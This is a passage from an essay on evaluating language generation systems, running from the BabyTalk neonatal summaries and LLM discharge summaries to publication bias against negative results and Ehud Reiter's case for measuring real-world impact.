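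BT-45 fell behind the experts where it omitted or separated the facts that pointed to the right decision. These faults fit the scores better than weak storytelling in general. If weak storytelling were the main problem, it should have lowered scores in most kinds of case, but BT-45 kept up with the experts in five out of eight. Good narrative might well have prevented some of these faults, but the experiment did not test that. A test would need two summaries with the same facts, only one of them written as a story.

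### Could a metric have found the problem?

Reiter and colleagues also checked whether comparing BT-45's texts with the experts' would have predicted how well BT-45's texts worked. They marked which events each text mentioned and measured the overlap on a scale from 0, for no events in common, to 1, for identical sets. The average was 0.21, so BT-45 and the experts had chosen very different content. But the overlap in a case did not correlate significantly with the gap in scores. Evidently, a summary could sometimes differ greatly from the experts' and still support equally good decisions.

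With 24 cases, only a correlation stronger than about 0.4 would have been statistically significant, so overlap may have had some weak predictive value. It would still have been a poor substitute for the experiment, because an overlap score counts every missing event equally, while the effect of leaving out an artefact depends on whether the sensor is what needs attention.

The published result on structure is unclear. The researchers compared features such as the number and size of paragraphs, and wrote that differences in structure "did correlate" with differences in scores. In the next paragraph, they concluded that simple measures of content and structure do not seem to be good predictors. A missing "not" would explain the contradiction, but they gave no figure to settle it, so only the finding about content is usable.

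### BT-Nurse on the ward

A later system, BT-Nurse, summarised a baby's 12-hour nursing shift for the nurse finishing it or the one taking over. The team arranged its summaries by physiological system, such as breathing or circulation, as recommended in the analysis of BT-45. In *BT-Nurse*, Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe a two-month test at the Edinburgh unit. The software took live data from the hospital's records and produced each summary in under a minute, without nurses having to enter extra data.

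Fifty-four nurses gave 165 assessments of summaries about 31 babies in their care. They agreed that the summary was understandable in 90% of assessments, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. They seldom disagreed, and most of the remaining answers were neutral. The significance tests (p<0.001 for each question) were easy to pass, because they show only that the answers were not evenly split between agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

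The accuracy figure is the most worrying of these. Of 237 separate comments from nurses, 46 were about incorrect content. For example, an error in how BT-Nurse read the database sometimes made it list a problem as current after staff had dealt with it. Another 109 comments were about missing content. Many of these concerned subjects the team had not attempted, since BT-Nurse covered only two of ten physiological systems, but some showed the limits of general rules. One nurse wanted the summary to give the size of a very small baby's breathing tube, which BT-Nurse never reported because it is usually unimportant.

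Only 11 comments were about the language, which suggests that it was good enough. Eight concerned narrative, such as missing causal links or a poor sense of the big picture, so this weakness remained. One nurse praised the software, writing that it "picked up the change in HR [heart rate] trend that I had not noticed".

The helpfulness ratings are hard to interpret. Hunter and colleagues asked outgoing nurses whether the text would help them write their own summary of the shift, but nurses in the unit did not normally write detailed summaries, so there was also no human text for comparison. A rating of 59% helpful cannot show whether BT-Nurse was better than the spoken handover and charts that nurses already had.

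BT-45's experiment was a task-based evaluation in a quiet room near the ward, and BT-Nurse's was a rating study on the ward itself, so neither measured any effect on the babies' care. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that BT-Nurse would need a lot more engineering before a clinical trial could measure patients' outcomes.

Such a trial might well have shown no clinical benefit. BT-45 had only done as well as trend graphs, and earlier research cited by van der Meulen and colleagues, including a randomised controlled trial, had found that installing displays of such graphs did not necessarily bring clinical improvements.

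The BabyTalk team was also working on summaries for parents. The quality of medical decisions would be the wrong measure of success for these summaries, since parents want to understand how their baby is doing and do not choose the treatment.

### Summaries by large language models

BT-45's scores do not show what current models can do. Its faults came from its rules about importance, grouping and time, which language models do not use to write. Recent studies also mostly concern a different task, summarising a patient's written records instead of raw sensor readings.

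*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a comparison at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, the reports written when a patient leaves hospital, without knowing which summary in each pair came from a language model. The model's summaries were less complete, more concise and about equally correct, and both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries.

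*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) found that the model's summaries needed less revision than those written by physicians. Physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard, and on average changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text by other physicians.

These models had an easier test than BT-45. Their summaries were compared with ones that doctors had written during ordinary work, whereas BT-45's were compared with texts that three specialists had drafted separately and then agreed on. The comparison with ordinary work is more useful to a hospital, because nobody there has hours to spend on each summary.

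Ratings and edits do not show whether a summary helps its reader to do anything. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which physicians answered questions about patients' records, with or without a model's summary. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, although 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would make the work faster and all said they were likely to use them. The researchers think the test underestimated the benefit, since doctors on a ward return to the same record many times between interruptions. They also found that some physicians ignored a summary completely after noticing what looked like a small mistake.

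## Should failures be published and real-world impact be measured?

STOP and BT-45 both did worse than their developers had hoped, but Reiter and his colleagues published the results. In their 2001 paper on the STOP trial, they noted that medical and physics journals often reported failed experiments, while papers on AI and language technology rarely did. Since experiments cannot all succeed, they reasoned that researchers were either designing experiments to favour the outcome they wanted or, as they thought more likely, not publishing their failures.

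The team had no count of unpublished experiments to support this. Hermansky and Morgan (2003) offered some evidence from speech recognition in *Show What You Know*. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely received a paper with a negative result unless it also had a positive one to get it accepted, and they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. Szpakowicz (2010) blamed reviewers as well in *Failure Is an Orphan (Let's Adopt)*, saying that an honest admission of inferior results prevented publication. Both explanations can be true, because authors who expect rejection have little reason to submit.

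When failures go unpublished, the published successes are less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods, only ten of which work. If their experiments detect eight of those ten, and 5% of the other 90 look successful by luck, the researchers will publish 12 or 13 successes, and over a third of these will be flukes. Readers who saw all 100 results would at least know that success was rare.

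Reiter and colleagues argued that the STOP trial was worth publishing even though it could not show why the letters had failed. They said that medical researchers treat each trial as a data point. Other people can then look for patterns across many trials, and they need the failures as much as the successes. For example, Cochrane's comparison of tailored and standard materials for smokers pools ten trials with equal contact. If researchers had published only the encouraging ones, the pooled estimate would have been too high, whatever had gone wrong in the others.

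Cochrane could combine these trials because they addressed nearly the same question and measured the same outcome. This made STOP a useful data point for doctors interested in letters to smokers, but NLG researchers had no similar trials to compare it with. In 2003 the team argued that people could still learn from STOP, and asked the AI community to consider how, when and why to report negative results.

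### When a failure may only be a bug

Hermansky and Morgan wanted more failures published, but they accepted that a negative result can come from a bug and does not by itself confirm any hypothesis. They also noted that random errors are more likely to make a system worse than better. If a new method fails because of a coding mistake or poorly chosen settings, the failure shows nothing about the idea behind it.

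Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, answer that successes have the same weakness, since a small improvement may depend on lucky settings or a careful choice of test sets. They want reviewers to judge successes and failures alike by the quality of the experiment. That is a fair rule for reviewers, but the two kinds of result still aren't equally informative. One sound experiment can show that a method works in some setting, while showing that it doesn't work requires researchers to rule out the other settings in which it might.

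This objection applies much less to failures of established methods, which many people have already built and tuned. Karl and colleagues distinguish these from failures of new methods. In 1994, for example, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analysed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, struggled to learn connections between distant steps. The signal that corrects the network during training faded as it passed back through the sequence. Three years later, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design that dealt with this weakness.

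The objection is also weaker when someone is deciding whether to use a finished system. A doctor deciding whether to send STOP's letters doesn't need to know whether the idea of tailoring or a badly chosen rule was at fault, because the letters contain the fault either way. Reiter and colleagues acknowledged that NLG researchers do need to know. BT-45 was more useful to them because the team could find likely causes in the texts, such as the missing artefacts and the scattered temperatures.

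Szpakowicz set a stricter standard. He wanted a compelling idea, a thorough experiment that others could repeat, and an author who could convince readers that the expected outcome was impossible. The STOP trial would not meet this standard because it left four explanations open. Karl and colleagues ask for surprising results, usable code and, ideally, an explanation, but would accept a paper that offered only an intuition and some questions for others to pursue.

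If editors required an explanation, they would reject the unexplained failures that the data-point argument is meant to get published, and the published record would remain skewed. Hermansky and Morgan's rule fits that argument better because it would base publication on the importance of the question and how skilfully the researchers tried to answer it. To put something like this into practice, Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge a paper with its results removed and see the results only in a second round.

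### Where failures appear now

The STOP team published its failure in the *BMJ*, at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, without needing a special outlet. Good journals and conferences evidently accept some failures, although few authors can report a trial with 2,553 people.

Researchers in the wider field of natural language processing (NLP) now also have a workshop devoted to the subject, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Its organisers have called for papers for a seventh edition, alongside the large EMNLP conference in Budapest in October 2026. The workshop's archive lists 15 to 26 entries a year from 2020 to 2025, a tiny share of the field's output. EMNLP and its associated events had around 3,000 papers in 2024 alone.

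The 2026 *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, was about negative results and limitations of large language models. In a 2020 call for papers, organisers of the same series preferred authors to explain why a method had failed, but did not require this if they could show why the result mattered. Szpakowicz recommended the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results in NLP and ML* in 2010, but in 2024 Karl and colleagues reported little recent activity there.

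### Four ways to measure impact

Publishing every failure would still reveal little about benefits to users if all the experiments measured scores on test sets. Karl and colleagues cite a review of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers found 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising, and judged that none of the models was of any clinical use.

In his 2025 article *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter describes four ways to find out whether a deployed system helps. One is a clinical trial, and he gives STOP as an example.

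An A/B test applies the same idea to a website by randomly showing visitors one of two versions. Ben Russell and Duncan Gillespie (2016) ran one with 88,106 visitors to an online shop who needed translations of customer reviews. Some saw translations from a general system and others saw translations from a system customised for the shop. The second group viewed more pages, put more items in their baskets and had an 8.7% higher conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy something). If this is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, a shop that had sold to 200 of every 10,000 visitors would now sell to about 217.

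Sales are the shop's KPI, though, and shoppers may want something else. A translation that made reviews sound warmer than the originals could also raise sales while misleading shoppers.

A before-and-after study compares the same key performance indicator before and after an organisation starts using a system. Researchers can often use data from routine work instead of organising a special experiment. Reiter's example is Moramarco's study, in which 20 clinicians finished their notes 9% faster with the software. Reiter knew of no paper in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the field's main conferences and journals, that described such a study in enough detail.

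In an observational study, researchers measure only what happens when the system is used. Adil Nygaard and colleagues (2024) built software that alerts bank credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. People checked 3,500 of its alerts and classified 23% as new information, which Reiter counts as useful. This is much weaker evidence of impact than the other examples provide. It doesn't show whether the officers would soon have heard the news anyway, whether they made better lending decisions, or how much time they lost on the other 77%.

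### How rare are such studies?

Reiter began his survey with the 122 papers in the Industry Track of EMNLP 2024, which covers practical applications. He read the abstracts, followed up the likely ones and found ten papers with impact data. The best search terms he could find for identifying similar papers elsewhere were "A/B test" and "deployed", but only six of the ten papers had either term in the title or abstract.

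In March 2025 he searched the titles and abstracts of all 105,850 papers in the ACL Anthology for these and three similar phrases. He found 537 papers, of which 41 gave figures for the impact of a deployed system. Four Industry Track papers that the keywords had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

| Type of study | Papers | Described in moderate detail |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 37 | 10 |
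| Observational study | 6 | 3 |
| Before-and-after study | 1 | 0 |
| Clinical trial | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 14 |

STOP is the only clinical trial. Reiter set a low standard for moderate detail, requiring only half a page and a single table or figure. Saket Maheshwary and colleagues described a metric evaluation of their address-matching software at length, but used only a few sentences to report that it had reduced delivery defects by 8.79% in live use. Reiter finds that reduction far more impressive than the metric scores.

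Reiter's best estimate of the true share is 0.1%, with a range from 0.05% to 0.2%. The correction he cites gives a lower figure. If the keywords find six papers in ten, the 41 papers they found imply about 68 in all, or between 0.06% and 0.07% of the archive. But that hit rate is very uncertain because it is based on ten papers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the share between 0.04% and 0.15%. Reiter also chose the keywords by looking at those same ten papers, so they probably work less well on others. His 0.1% is therefore a reasonable guess, but the calculation doesn't establish it.

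Reiter did the search alone, so nobody checked how consistently he decided which papers qualified. A few mistakes would hardly affect his conclusion, since even three times his estimate would be a very small share. The choice of papers to count matters more, because the archive includes theoretical work and other papers for which Reiter would not expect an impact evaluation. He would expect one at least some of the time in Industry Track papers, and 8% of those had one.

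He also deliberately left out medical journals, although he knew they contained trials and before-and-after studies of language technology. The figure therefore measures NLP researchers' interest in impact, not how much is known about the technology's effects. STOP illustrates the difference, because its detailed results appeared in a medical journal.

### Can cheaper tests stand in for real use?

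When Reiter made the same case on his blog in 2023, a reader objected that metrics were meant to be a cheap substitute for measuring impact. The reader argued that a trial was almost always too expensive, and far too slow for a field in which someone can change a system's behaviour by rewriting its instructions.

Reiter answered that nobody knows whether metrics predict impact. Medical researchers also use substitute measures, but they can check them against trials that measured real outcomes, and adjust the measures if the results don't match. NLP has too few impact studies to make such checks. He did not object to companies choosing features by their effect on profits, but he thought people who claim to do science should measure meaningful outcomes at least some of the time.

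This answers the complaint about cost well, because checking a metric requires some trials, but not one for every new version. It is less convincing about speed, because a metric that predicted impact for one generation of systems might not predict it for the next, and researchers would then have to keep repeating the expensive studies.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), compared low-cost tests with the performance of real people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations, name the possible conditions and decide what to do.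 They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing what to do and better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

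The conversations help to explain the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of them, much less often than when they worked alone, and people often left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

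Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have revealed this. The models usually reached the pass mark on relevant questions from medical licensing exams, sometimes scoring over 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

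In his 2026 paper *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter calls this study a good example of impact evaluation, though he adds that real patients with their own health problems would be better. The study doesn't meet his own 2025 definition, because the participants were not ill and the researchers had not deployed a system in normal use. It is a large task-based evaluation. It provides strong evidence for testing systems with people, but it cannot show whether a good task-based evaluation would predict what happens after deployment.

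The study by Bean and colleagues also illustrates the problem of delay. They collected data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released much more capable models. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether people would get better results with them. A model that asked more questions might well close some of the gap, but finding out would require another test with people.

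### Cost, partners and incentives

STOP's £75,000 trial is a poor guide to the cost of impact evaluation in general, because a website can automatically assign visitors to two versions and record what they buy. Reiter and colleagues found that smaller experiments in the STOP project, such as asking people which of two letters they preferred, gave clearer answers for a fraction of the money. But some were cheap because they were too small to be conclusive, and others because they used data gathered for the trial. The trial also improved the software, because the team had to make it handle inconsistent answers and badly scanned questionnaires.

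The need for a partner is harder to avoid. A university group can write a program and test it on a shared data set without anyone's permission, but to measure impact it needs a hospital or company that will use the program and allow publication of the results. This may be why 32 of Reiter's 45 papers were in industry tracks. Companies have users, but they also have a reason to publish the tests in which their products did well. More impact evaluation could produce another one-sided literature unless failures are published too.

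In a 2023 post, Reiter suggests one remedy, which is to publish retrospectives on products that succeeded or failed in use. He praises Eliza Strickland's account of IBM's Watson in health care, which describes, among other things, how hard it was to keep the software up to date with medical findings.

Shared test sets drove progress in speech recognition and machine translation, as Reiter agrees. They let many groups compare their systems on the same material. Impact evaluations seldom allow this, because different systems usually have different users. But Reiter argues that test sets cannot show how well a system works in complicated real situations, and that researchers can raise their scores without making a system more useful. These arguments support using both kinds of evaluation. Reiter doesn't ask for impact evaluations in papers on theory, cognitive science or early ideas, and wants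 them mainly for systems that researchers propose for real use.

Even then, a KPI can miss rare disasters. Reiter's 2026 paper gives the example of a medical system that produces good text 99.9% of the time and harmful text otherwise, which he considers unacceptable. A trial that gave 850 people one text each would have a 43% chance of including no harmful text. He therefore expects safety evaluation, which looks for a system's worst behaviour, to grow in importance alongside impact evaluation. He also wants more qualitative work, such as interviews, and notes that Sayash Kapoor, Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan (2024) consider good qualitative studies more meaningful than quantitative ones for AI in law.

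Many researchers and doctoral students have told Reiter that nobody taught them how to evaluate impact. He proposes tutorials, panel discussions and talks at the main conferences, special conference tracks for impact studies, and grants that require an impact study, perhaps starting in medicine. Training would help people who already have access to users. For everyone else the grants look more promising, since they could pay for staff time and give a hospital a reason to take part. A special track would help most if it used the two-round review that Karl and colleagues suggest. Reviewers would first judge a study without knowing whether the system had succeeded, though the results would still count in the final decision.
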